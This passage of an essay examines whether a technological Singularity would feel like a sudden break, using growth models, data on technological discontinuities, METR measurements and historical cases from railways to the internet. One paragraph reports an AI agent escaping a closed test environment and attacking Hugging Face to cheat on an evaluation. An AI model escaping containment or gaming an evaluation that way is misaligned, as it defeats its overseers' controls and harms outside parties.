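Kelly could answer that people assign significance only afterward. The philosopher Arthur Danto pointed out that nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because nobody knew how long it would last. Similarly, S. could not have known on the hay that he would never pray again. If a moment becomes important only in retrospect, the people living through it may have felt nothing unusual, as Kelly claims.

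This works only for some moments, since the widower knows at once that something has happened to him. An account of how a transition feels from day to day can leave out the moments that people recognize only later, but an account of what the transition did to people has to include them. Kelly allows for significance in hindsight, so the objection applies more to his prediction that life will seem ordinary during the transition.

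People also disagree about which moments are significant. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Some people dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt, according to Fortune (2026), while Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about this and other advances. Riemer and Peter quote Altman as saying of the Singularity, "I've been waiting for this my whole life", but they think he is wrong that it has arrived.

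First Things' *The Singularity Has Already Happened* puts the decisive moment two thousand years ago. The essay draws on René Girard, who argued that ancient societies restored peace by uniting against a scapegoat, and that the crucifixion revealed the scapegoat's innocence. On his theory, this revelation made science possible, because people stopped blaming victims for disasters, and it gave the West its sense that history moves toward something new. For a reader who accepts this, the only true singularity was the Incarnation, and no AI system could be another. This disagreement with Bratton could remain even if both sides agreed on every measurement of what machines can do.

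The moments can be real despite such disagreements. Two families can remember different days as the ones that changed everything, and each can be right about itself. But the disagreements make it hard to infer "humanity has passed a turning point" from "this changed my life". Newtson's viewers agreed about the boundaries partly because they were all watching the same film, while the families are recalling different experiences.

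### The Singularity as a Rapture

Critics of looking for a decisive moment most often say that it turns a forecast into a religion. In The Technium, Kelly compares the Singularity with the Rapture, when some Christians believe Jesus will lift believers from their ordinary lives into heaven without their dying. In Kurzweil's version, as Kelly describes it, people only have to live until the Singularity to live forever. Kelly considers the two hopes almost identical.

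*Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) compares the work of Kurzweil and Moravec with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts. In both, people feel trapped in a failing world and expect a glorious new one that they will enter in a changed form. Some of the religious texts describe a reign of peace on Earth before the final transformation, and Kurzweil and Moravec likewise expect technology to bring a paradise before machines replace biological life. Vinge's phrase "blink of an eye" also resembles Saint Paul's statement that the dead would rise "in the twinkling of an eye".

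Geraci and Robinson also describe the Panacea Society, a religious community founded in 1919 in Bedford, England, which its members believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after waiting most of her life for Jesus to return.

More feared that the idea of the Singularity would encourage this sort of waiting. In his exchange with Kurzweil, he called people "Passive Singularitarians" if they saw the Singularity as a form of salvation and concluded that they need not take responsibility for the future. He already knew of people who wanted to live far longer but apparently did not exercise or eat well, because they expected medicine to cure aging in time. He thought the temptation was greatest when people imagined that the Singularity would arrive on a specific date as the inevitable result of other people's work. Sandberg had a similar worry about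 the idea that people will transcend their humanity. He thought the idea was so overwhelming that it made people feel helpless, and that they used it to end discussions, as believers do when they say that something is God's will.

James saw that expecting a sudden change can shape what people experience. In a passage reproduced on The Victorian Web, he complained that revivalist preachers considered a conversion perfect only if the convert first despaired and was then miraculously released. He thought it unquestionable that some saints grow in holiness gradually, and that suggestion and imitation gave revival conversions their particular form. Someone who spends years among people who expect a decisive moment in AI may therefore be more likely to experience one. The experience will be sincere, but the expectation makes it weaker evidence that anything decisive has happened.

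An essay published by the Social Science Research Council goes further, concluding that because warnings about AI resemble old prophecies, they matter less for policy than as expressions of ancient anxieties. This does not follow, since people told stories about flying for thousands of years before anyone built an airplane. The resemblance may help explain why someone finds the Singularity attractive or terrifying, and it is a reason to check the evidence with extra care, but we can't use it to predict what machines will be able to do.

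Kurzweil answered More that the human wish for salvation is "not necessarily irrational". He suggested that people may have this wish in order to anticipate the Singularity, and that irrational belief systems have hijacked the Singularity, not the other way around. The writer C. S. Lewis argued similarly that people have desires, such as hunger, because something exists that satisfies them. But hunger evolved in animals that had food to eat, while none of our ancestors lived through a Singularity, so evolution could not have favored those who anticipated one. Kurzweil could reasonably make the more modest point that wanting not to die is no less sensible because religions have also promised escape from death. That defends the hope but gives no reason to expect the Singularity. Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity and warned that technology could still go badly wrong on the way to the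 Singularity.

The significance objection does not depend on a hope of salvation or a single decisive date. Researchers can look for turning points without assuming where they are. In *Living in History*, Norman Brown and colleagues (2009) asked people in several countries to think aloud while dating ordinary events from their own lives. Bosnians often dated events by their civil war, and people from the Turkish city of Izmit by the 1999 earthquake. New Yorkers tested after the attacks of September 11, 2001, did not date events by the attacks. Brown and colleagues concluded that even a historically important public event organizes personal memory only when its effect on people's lives is direct, forceful and prolonged.

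By this test, most people might never date their memories by the Hugging Face attack or a famous machine-written proof, and a Gradualist would be right that their lives went on as before. But a translator might date hers by the year her clients stopped hiring her.

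## Whether technical progress itself comes in jumps

A translator might lose most of her clients in one year because translation programs suddenly became much better, or because they improved by the same small amount every month until they were good enough for her clients. She could remember the year the same way in either case, but the difference matters for Gradualism. If measured progress often jumps, even people who follow the technology closely will sometimes have an abrupt change to notice. If it rarely jumps, a felt break must usually come from a threshold or from a change in people's own lives.

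### How computers could speed up their own improvement

In his conversation with More, Kurzweil described a simple model that he had discussed with Moravec. *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* is the power of those computers. Computers help people make discoveries, so the model assumes that knowledge grows at a rate equal to *V*. How the two grow over time depends on how much computing power a given amount of knowledge provides.

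Kurzweil first assumed that power (*V*) is proportional to knowledge (*W*). Without the constants, *V* = *W*, and knowledge grows exponentially, at a rate equal to its current amount. If *W* starts at 1, it equals *eᵗ* at time *t* and doubles about every 0.69 units of time.

Moravec thought this was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. One might halve the steps in a calculation, and another might fit twice as many circuits on a chip. Ten inventions that each double a computer's power would make it 1,024 times as powerful, but only 11 times as powerful if their gains added up. If *V* rises exponentially with *W* in this way, both become infinite at a finite date. But Moravec admitted that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and the two men agreed that the truth lay between their assumptions.

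One case in between is *V* = *W*². Kurzweil got this by supposing that knowledge increases both the power of each computer and the resources that people spend on computers. Knowledge then grows at a rate of *W*², and if it starts at 1, the solution is *W* = 1/(1 − *t*). It reaches 2 when *t* is 1/2, 4 when *t* is 3/4, and 8 when *t* is 7/8. The doublings take 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a unit of time, and infinitely many of them fit in before *t* = 1. (Kurzweil's own version has an extra constant term, which changes the formula but still leads to infinity.)

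Sandberg's general rule is that if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, it reaches infinity at a finite date whenever that power is greater than 1. The table shows how long each doubling takes for three powers.

| Rate at which *W* grows | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *W* | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| *W* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
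| *W*² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Exponential growth is the boundary between growth that slows down and growth that runs away, and a small change in the formula is enough to cross it. If knowledge starts at 1 and its growth rate equals its current level raised to the power 1.1, it becomes infinite at *t* = 10. At *t* = 1 it has reached only 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential, so the two would be hard to tell apart from early measurements. Kurzweil noted how easily such formulas produce a singularity, and he avoided one in his forecasts by assuming that spending on computers grows exponentially regardless of knowledge. Sandberg doubts this assumption because knowledge presumably makes the economy richer, and any such feedback would make knowledge become infinite in finite time again.

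Kelly's claim that every point on the curve looks alike is therefore true only of exponentials. On the exponential *e^t*, the value half a unit of time ago is always 61 percent of the current value. On the hyperbola 1/(1 − *t*), it is 50 percent of the current value when *t* is 0.5, 17 percent when *t* is 0.9, and 2 percent when *t* is 0.99. Because this percentage keeps falling, someone living on a hyperbola could tell from her own records that the present was unusual.

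Physical limits would stop the growth before it became infinite. Sandberg points out that even a civilization expanding at the speed of light could reach only a volume proportional to the cube of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually exceeds cubic growth. A famous 1960 model fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity in 2026, but population stopped following the curve around 1970.

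Hyperbolas can still be useful descriptions of the past. Felten wrote for CITP that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. In a comment on his post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that almost every measure of human output has done so over the long run. Population, for example, once grew at 0.001 percent a year, then at 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent, with doubling times of about 70,000, 7,000, 700 and 70 years. Christiano agreed that growth must eventually slow, but he thought the real question was whether it could first reach 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would count as a singularity.

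A hyperbola can still rise abruptly if it stops far short of infinity. If 1/(1 − *t*) grows from 1 to 1,000 and then stops, the last tenfold increase takes less than 1 percent of the total time.

### The search for jumps in earlier technologies

To find out how often real technologies jump, which we can't learn from equations, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at historical records. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the group collected possible examples of jumps, chose a measure for each, and worked out how fast it had been improving. It then expressed each departure from the trend in years of progress. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new device that reaches 800 delivers 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years.

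The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. It called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly did not belong to it. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, which appeared in 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) and accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in an average trend. The researchers had picked trends they thought likely to jump, so 32 percent is a loose upper limit for technology in general.

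*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, counted 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a third of those would pass a stricter test like AI Impacts', which would lower the share to 8 percent. Both surveys depend on judgments about what counts as a jump.

The ten events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) include the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, and a German gun of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about 1 mile. The largest jump of the twentieth century was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, chemists had improved explosives from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, a jump equal to roughly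 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Until 1919, ships held every record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop, about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. The Wright brothers' first airplane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, about as fast as the best liners would be in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Airplanes improved in both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but none of that progress showed up in the record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Someone who tracked their range could have seen the jump coming.

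Other jumps depend on the choice of measure. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was an enormous advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But a hyperbola fits the warships' growth better, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The hyperbola reaches infinite size in the late 1860s, so it inevitably stopped fitting. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

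Famous inventions often produced no jump. Penicillin caused none in any of the syphilis statistics the group examined, and deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, may have produced a jump equal to 10 to 25 years of progress, but the earlier data are poor, and American cotton production was already growing just as fast.

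Such inventions support the historian George Basalla's argument in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that everything people make is based on something made earlier. Whitney's gin was preceded by the charkha, a hand-cranked roller gin that people in India had used for centuries. The first transistor, with fine wires touching a crystal, resembled the crystal detectors in early radios, and Edison modeled his electric lighting system on gas lighting. Basalla thought people overlook this continuity because they forget earlier inventions and make heroes of inventors, and because they mistake a large social effect for a large technical step.

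Basalla's argument is about where designs come from, though, and a design can have obvious ancestors and still perform far better than any of them. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima fired one piece of uranium into another along a gun barrel. Its designers borrowed the barrel from artillery, but the energy came from splitting atoms, which no earlier weapon had done. Basalla's argument therefore doesn't rule out the jumps that AI Impacts measured.

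The pattern most relevant to the Singularity may be how fast technologies improved after a jump. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, such a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that someone should check. The highest working temperature of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new material caused a jump in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year from then on. If this pattern is common, people who have just lived through a jump should not expect progress to return to its earlier rate.

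### Hanson's series of faster modes

Hanson found a similar pattern in the economy as a whole. According to Sandberg, he fitted curves to estimates of total world production over the past two million years, and a sequence of exponentials fitted best, better than a hyperbola. The exponentials correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry. Production doubled about every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third. On this account, growth is steady for most of history rather than always accelerating, but on rare occasions the economy shifts to a much faster mode.

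The farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times as fast as the farming economy. If the economy doubles roughly the same number of times in each mode of growth, the next shift should come this century. A similar increase in the growth rate would then make the economy double every nine to sixteen days.

How long a shift between modes takes is especially important for how the transition feels. In Hanson's data, each shift took less time than a single doubling had taken in the old mode. The shift from farming to industry could therefore have taken up to nine centuries, so it would not be surprising if many people never felt a sudden break. By the same pattern, a shift out of the industrial mode would take at most about six years. Gradualists who point out that people adapted easily to earlier transitions are relying on cases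 that may have been far slower than the next one.

Hanson also worked out how machine intelligence could cause such a shift. At first computers complement human workers, so demand for skilled people rises. As the machines become cheaper and more capable, they begin to replace people, and wages fall along with the price of computers. Companies can also manufacture machine workers without waiting decades for people to grow up. In this model the economy soon doubles in months instead of years, and the transition could take only a few years.

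The evidence for the pattern is thin, because it rests on only two shifts and nobody has good figures for Stone Age production. But the model allows a version of the Singularity thesis that requires neither infinite growth nor a machine that redesigns itself overnight.

### Thorstad's objections to runaway growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers on the Singularity have not justified their assumptions about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that they will then improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that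 needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it.

Like Hanson, he argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies kept spending more on research. By 2014, each unit of research achieved about one-eighteenth as much as in 1971.

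The figures for chips are less discouraging than they look. Over those 43 years, the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, assuming it doubled every two years. If the amount of research had grown in proportion to the power of the chips, the doublings would have come faster and faster. It didn't, because people were doing the research, and better chips did not create more people. Machines that do research might remove that limit. Thorstad rightly replies that the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them, but whether progress speeds up also depends on how quickly the number and ability of the researchers grow.

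His next reason is bottlenecks, which More also pointed to. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but the last tenth not at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Mining, building factories and generating electricity all take time. Such bottlenecks rule out Bostrom's infinity, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year, the pace Altman suggested.

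Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow progress. Transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

Finally, he argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Programs for chess, Go, weather forecasting and predicting the shapes of proteins used exponentially more computing power over the years, but their performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

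Whether progress counts as a straight line depends partly on the unit. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, in which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves in a straight line on that scale, but the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each decade. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so Thorstad and his opponents need to say what they are measuring before he can show that it has grown slowly or they can show that it has grown exponentially.

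Thorstad also examines two philosophers' defenses of the thesis. One is David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines. His evidence was that Alan Turing, only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him and still could not have designed a computer.

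Bostrom argued that the speed of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further progress, and gave reasons to expect the difficulty to stay low. One was that people could train a machine on the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad agrees that such steps would help, but he sees no reason to think they would keep helping through a thousandfold rise in intelligence.

The best recent evidence on bottlenecks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent over two months examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research,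 and was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers a strong view of bottlenecks refuted. On that view, extra research effort should achieve little unless computing power also grows faster, but progress had roughly doubled without this. He thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". He also expects AI progress to become two to three times faster once machines do all AI research, even if it never accelerates after that. Thorstad could accept this, since he argues against sustained acceleration. But three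 years of progress in one would matter a great deal to people who need time to adapt.

### What METR's smooth trend can hide

Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon is now the obvious candidate. Researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds in about half of its attempts.

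*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

METR had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, which means it grew a little more than threefold a year. The exponential has since become steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a similar acceleration in several measures to around 2024, when companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A hyperbola would produce a shorter doubling time, but so would Hanson's model if AI moved once from one exponential to a faster one. One such change isn't enough to determine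 which is right. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier version of the test, predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The November figure doesn't show a slowdown yet.

The trend is measured less precisely than a line on a chart suggests. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range of uncertainty for a leading model of early 2026 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress, so a sudden advance worth half a year could easily go undetected.

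It also covers only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that AI systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI does much worse on real research inside companies than the famous charts imply. He says that at an 80 percent success rate, the length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extending METR's trend would suggest.

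Even an accurate average can hide jumps in single abilities. Suppose a test covers a hundred skills, and each month a program goes from useless to excellent at one of them. Its average score rises by one point a month for more than eight years, even though it learned every skill in a single jump. Grace also expected narrow trends to be more uneven than broad ones, but she was not sure and noted that the opposite can happen. Rockets may fly steadily higher from year to year, but the altitude record for all flying machines turns sharply upward when rockets overtake the other machines.

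Real AI systems are uneven in this way, though less extremely. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 23 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46 percent in October. By type of work, they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring the training of new models, 35 percent at launching it, and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. An engineer who monitors training would have a very different view of AI from a colleague who writes that code, and neither would learn much about her own job from the average.

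Steady improvement can also make a program capable of a whole job quite suddenly. Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right. A program that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time finishes the job correctly 35 percent of the time. When its success rate at each step reaches 99 percent, it finishes correctly 90 percent of the time. A manager who won't use a program that fails at the job more than one time in ten would keep her staff throughout that improvement and could replace them at the end.

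## How people experienced earlier technological changes at the time

Kelly expects people to recognize a great technological transition only in hindsight. Letters, diaries, newspapers and surveys from the time test this better than later memories, because people who remember a day as the start of an era already know what followed. These sources show that people sometimes felt a break within hours, but sometimes adopted an equally important technology with little sense that anything had ended.

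### The railway

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened on September 15, 1830. Londoners had already paid a shilling each in 1808 to watch a steam locomotive run around a circular track, according to Times Higher Education's *Sublime interventions*. But Paul Fyfe, in *On the Opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, 1830*, considers the 1830 line the first railway in the modern form, because it connected two big industrial cities and relied on steam locomotives. Early English trains averaged 20 to 30 miles per hour, about three times the speed of a stagecoach.

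Some early passengers recorded how train travel felt. The politician Thomas Creevey took a trial trip in November 1829 and timed it with his watch. He wrote to his stepdaughter that it was really flying, and that he could not stop thinking that the smallest accident would kill everyone. The trip gave him a headache, and he decided never to take another, according to *Contemporary Comments*, a collection of quotations about the line. The actress Fanny Kemble rode the train the following August, aged 20. In a letter quoted in the Science and Industry Museum's *Fanny Kemble* (2018), she wrote that no fairy tale was half so wonderful. She was just as happy at the opening until her mother, who was terrified and could think only of how to escape, changed seats to join her.

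Others thought they were living through a turning point in history. The clergyman Edward Stanley, who reported on the opening for a magazine, wrote that locomotives were establishing "a fresh era in the state of society" whose final results nobody could foresee. Henry Booth, the railway's treasurer, wrote that it had suddenly changed people's ideas of time and space, though he also had a financial interest in promoting it. When lines opened from Paris to Rouen and Orléans in 1843, the poet Heinrich Heine felt a "tremendous foreboding" and compared the railway to gunpowder and printing. They were right about the size of the change. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that within five years the Liverpool line was carrying half a million passengers a year, and that goods that had taken 20 hours by canal took 2 by rail.

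Passengers also began to treat the train as something familiar almost immediately. A traveler known only as E.W.S. made the trip about two weeks after the opening and described it for a village magazine, which The National Archives' *What was rail travel like in 1830?* quotes. He was moving too fast to make out the faces of people beside the track, and another train passed before he could tell what it carried. But when his train stopped for water, the passengers told the conductor to drive on or hold hard, as if he were changing horses at an inn. Outside Liverpool, the crew replaced the engine with four donkeys for the last stretch. Rao would expect people to think of a train as a kind of stagecoach, but E.W.S. was still astonished.

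The astonishment faded within a generation. In 1825 a writer in the *Quarterly Review* thought nothing could be more absurd than locomotives going twice as fast as stagecoaches. By 1839 a writer in the same magazine was complaining of "our present simmering rate of travelling". The historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch, in *Railroad Space and Railroad Time*, argues that people like Heine had learned what distance was from coaches, which took them slowly through the country between two towns, so the train seemed to abolish that country. By the winter of 1874–75, the poet Stéphane Mallarmé was describing Parisians who took the train south for the sun and paid no attention to the landscape. In his fashion magazine, he listed railway stations beside theaters and bookshops. This change was only partly due to people adapting, since Heine had died in 1856 and many of Mallarmé's readers had never traveled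 any other way.

In *The Annihilation of Space* (2021), Alexis Litvine argues that historians such as Schivelbusch rely too much on a few vocal writers. He traces the phrase "annihilation of space and time" to a 1727 satire, in which Alexander Pope apparently invented it as an example of ridiculous exaggeration. By 1838 a future prime minister was using it seriously. Litvine found that the main concern about railways in the newspapers of the 1820s and early 1830s was whether they were sound investments, while over the whole century it was accidents. He found no popular movement against a shrinking world, and people took to the trains quickly.

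This is good evidence that few people shared the dismay of writers like Wordsworth and Ruskin, but weaker evidence that people were not astonished, because newspapers report crashes and share prices whatever passengers feel. Astonishment was not confined to the educated. Alexander Somerville, who had started work as a farm laborer, wrote in the 1840s that his first sight of the line stood in his memory like an epoch in his life.

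Many people in the crowds had other concerns. In Manchester, Kemble saw a starved-looking weaver sitting at a loom that protesters had set up above the track. The crowd hissed the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, who opposed giving more people the vote. On the way to Manchester, a locomotive had run over William Huskisson, a member of Parliament, who died that evening. The *Times* correspondent put off describing the railway because it now seemed comparatively uninteresting. Regular service nevertheless began the next day, and the line carried 6,104 passengers in its first week.

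### The Atlantic cable

On August 5, 1858, ships finished laying the first telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. Before then, news from London took about ten days to reach New York. New Yorkers fired cannon and let off fireworks, which set fire to the roof of City Hall. The jeweler Tiffany sold pieces of leftover cable as souvenirs. George Templeton Strong, a New York lawyer, wrote in his diary that the *Herald* had called the cable the angel in the Book of Revelation who announces the end of time. He added that moderate people were calling it the greatest human achievement in history.

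Hardly any of the people celebrating had sent a message or expected to. The cable was also extremely slow and already failing, and its electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, damaged it further by applying about 2,000 volts. New York held its grandest parade on September 1, at about the time the cable stopped carrying intelligible messages. Some people then suspected that it had never worked.

The ship *Great Eastern* laid a lasting transatlantic telegraph cable in 1866. By most accounts the public took this more calmly than the 1858 cable, but the later cable changed how people did business. Claudia Steinwender's *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (2018) shows that once New York merchants could learn Liverpool's cotton prices within about a day, the price gap between the two cities became smaller and steadier. So the public felt the break eight years too early, over a cable that had achieved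 almost nothing. People can celebrate or fear what they expect a technology to do, and these expectations may be right in the long run but badly wrong about the date.

### Electricity in Paris and in the factories

The American historian Henry Adams spent much of the autumn of 1900 at the Paris world's fair, watching dynamos, the machines that generate electric current. In a letter that November, he told his friend John Hay that he sat over them by the hour and asked them, with infinite courtesy, where in hell they were going. *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he had privately printed in 1907, describes a more violent experience. In it, he began to feel the dynamo as a moral force, much as early Christians felt the Cross, and the sudden arrival of new forces had broken his "historical neck". He may have needed years to find words for the experience, or he may have exaggerated it when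 he wrote the book. The letter is better evidence of how he felt in Paris, and it shows that he was impressed and puzzled.

In a 1909 essay, Adams also tried to calculate where the dynamos would lead. He gave the mechanical age 300 years, up to 1900, and assumed that each later age would last the square root of the one before. The electrical age would then last about 17 years and the next about 4, bringing human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. The method makes no sense, because the result depends on the unit of time. If the mechanical age is measured as 3,600 months, the electrical age lasts only 60 months, or 5 years. But the essay is an early example of a writer feeling a break and then looking for a curve to confirm it.

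Factory owners adopted electric motors slowly. The economic historian Paul David, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), reports that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened a generating station in Manhattan. The share reached half only around 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through a system of overhead shafts and belts. At first many owners replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The bigger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter one-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This usually required a new factory, and owners often waited until the old one wore out. David attributes about half of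 the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to the spread of these motors.

Factories became electric at different times. A worker may well have remembered the week she moved to a new plant, but workers at other companies would have remembered a different year. The same was true of homes. The biographer Robert Caro interviewed people from a part of rural Texas where power lines arrived only in the late 1930s. One woman told him that she was driving home with her parents one night in 1939 when her mother mistook the glow of the new electric lights for a house fire. She was recalling this decades later, so her account can't show how strongly the family felt at the time. But if many families had such a night, people felt electrification as millions of small breaks spread over half a century, rather than as one large break.

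### The atomic bomb

On August 6, 1945, President Truman announced that an American plane had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, stayed up that night writing a response, according to The National WWII Museum's *From Hiroshima to Human Extinction*. He published it, as *Modern Man Is Obsolete*, on August 18. In the text that the magazine reprinted 25 years later, he wrote that nobody should need proof that "a new age was born" on August 6 (Cousins, 1970). He thought the fear of irrational death had intensified overnight, and he already called the time before that day "the old-fashioned rocket age".

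Others shared Cousins's sense of a sudden break. In *Modern Man Is Obsolete*, a review of the book Cousins made from the editorial, Tobin (1946) reported that it had won nationwide acclaim. Time's *Atomic Age* described Hiroshima as a door that had slammed and locked behind humanity, but also said that people were still fumbling with the problems of steam and electricity. This is clear evidence against Kelly's view as a general rule, because Cousins and his readers divided history into before and after within two weeks of the bombing. Later historians have mostly kept his date.

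Cousins recognized the break as it happened but was mistaken about most of its consequences. He correctly predicted that other countries would soon have the bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. But he thought national sovereignty was obsolete and the world needed a single government, and he expected people to spend no more than half of each week earning a living.

Most of the public was calmer than Cousins. In a Gallup poll that August, 85 percent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart analyzed surveys from 1946, in which most people thought there was a real danger of an atomic attack on the United States, but most also said they were not much worried about it.

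In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer traced the reaction to the atomic bomb through magazines, sermons, advertisements and songs. He found that fear and jokes began together. Washington's press club was serving an "atomic cocktail" almost at once, and in 1947 about 750,000 children sent off for an atomic bomb ring from a cereal company. In Boyer's account, the fear was intense for about two years and had dulled by 1950. It returned in the mid-1950s, when people learned about radioactive fallout, faded again after the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and came back around 1980. The weapons were there throughout, but people's attention to them rose and fell with events, which suggests that normalization is sometimes reversible.

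Michihiko Hachiya, a doctor in Hiroshima, was badly injured by the atomic bomb and kept a diary in his hospital for the next eight weeks. At first neither he nor his patients knew what kind of weapon had hit them. When he heard on August 15 that Japan had surrendered, he wrote that the word "surrender" had been a greater shock than the bombing of the city. Although the new weapon had injured him, at that moment he felt the end of the country he had believed in as the greater break.

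### The internet

The internet probably changed daily life more than the Atlantic cable did, but far fewer people can say when the change happened. In mid-1995, the organization that became the Pew Research Center found that 14 percent of American adults were online and 42 percent had never heard of the internet. Few users considered it essential, and email was the only part they used regularly. About half of adults were online by 2000 and 87 percent by early 2014. People came to need the internet more even after it was no longer new. The share of users who told Pew that it would be very hard to give up rose from 38 percent in 2006 to 53 percent in 2014.

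These surveys covered what people did online and whether they would miss it, but seldom whether they thought a new era had begun. Some enthusiasts did think so, but most people first went online alone, at a desk, on a day that meant nothing to their neighbors, and usually saw a slow-loading page of text first.

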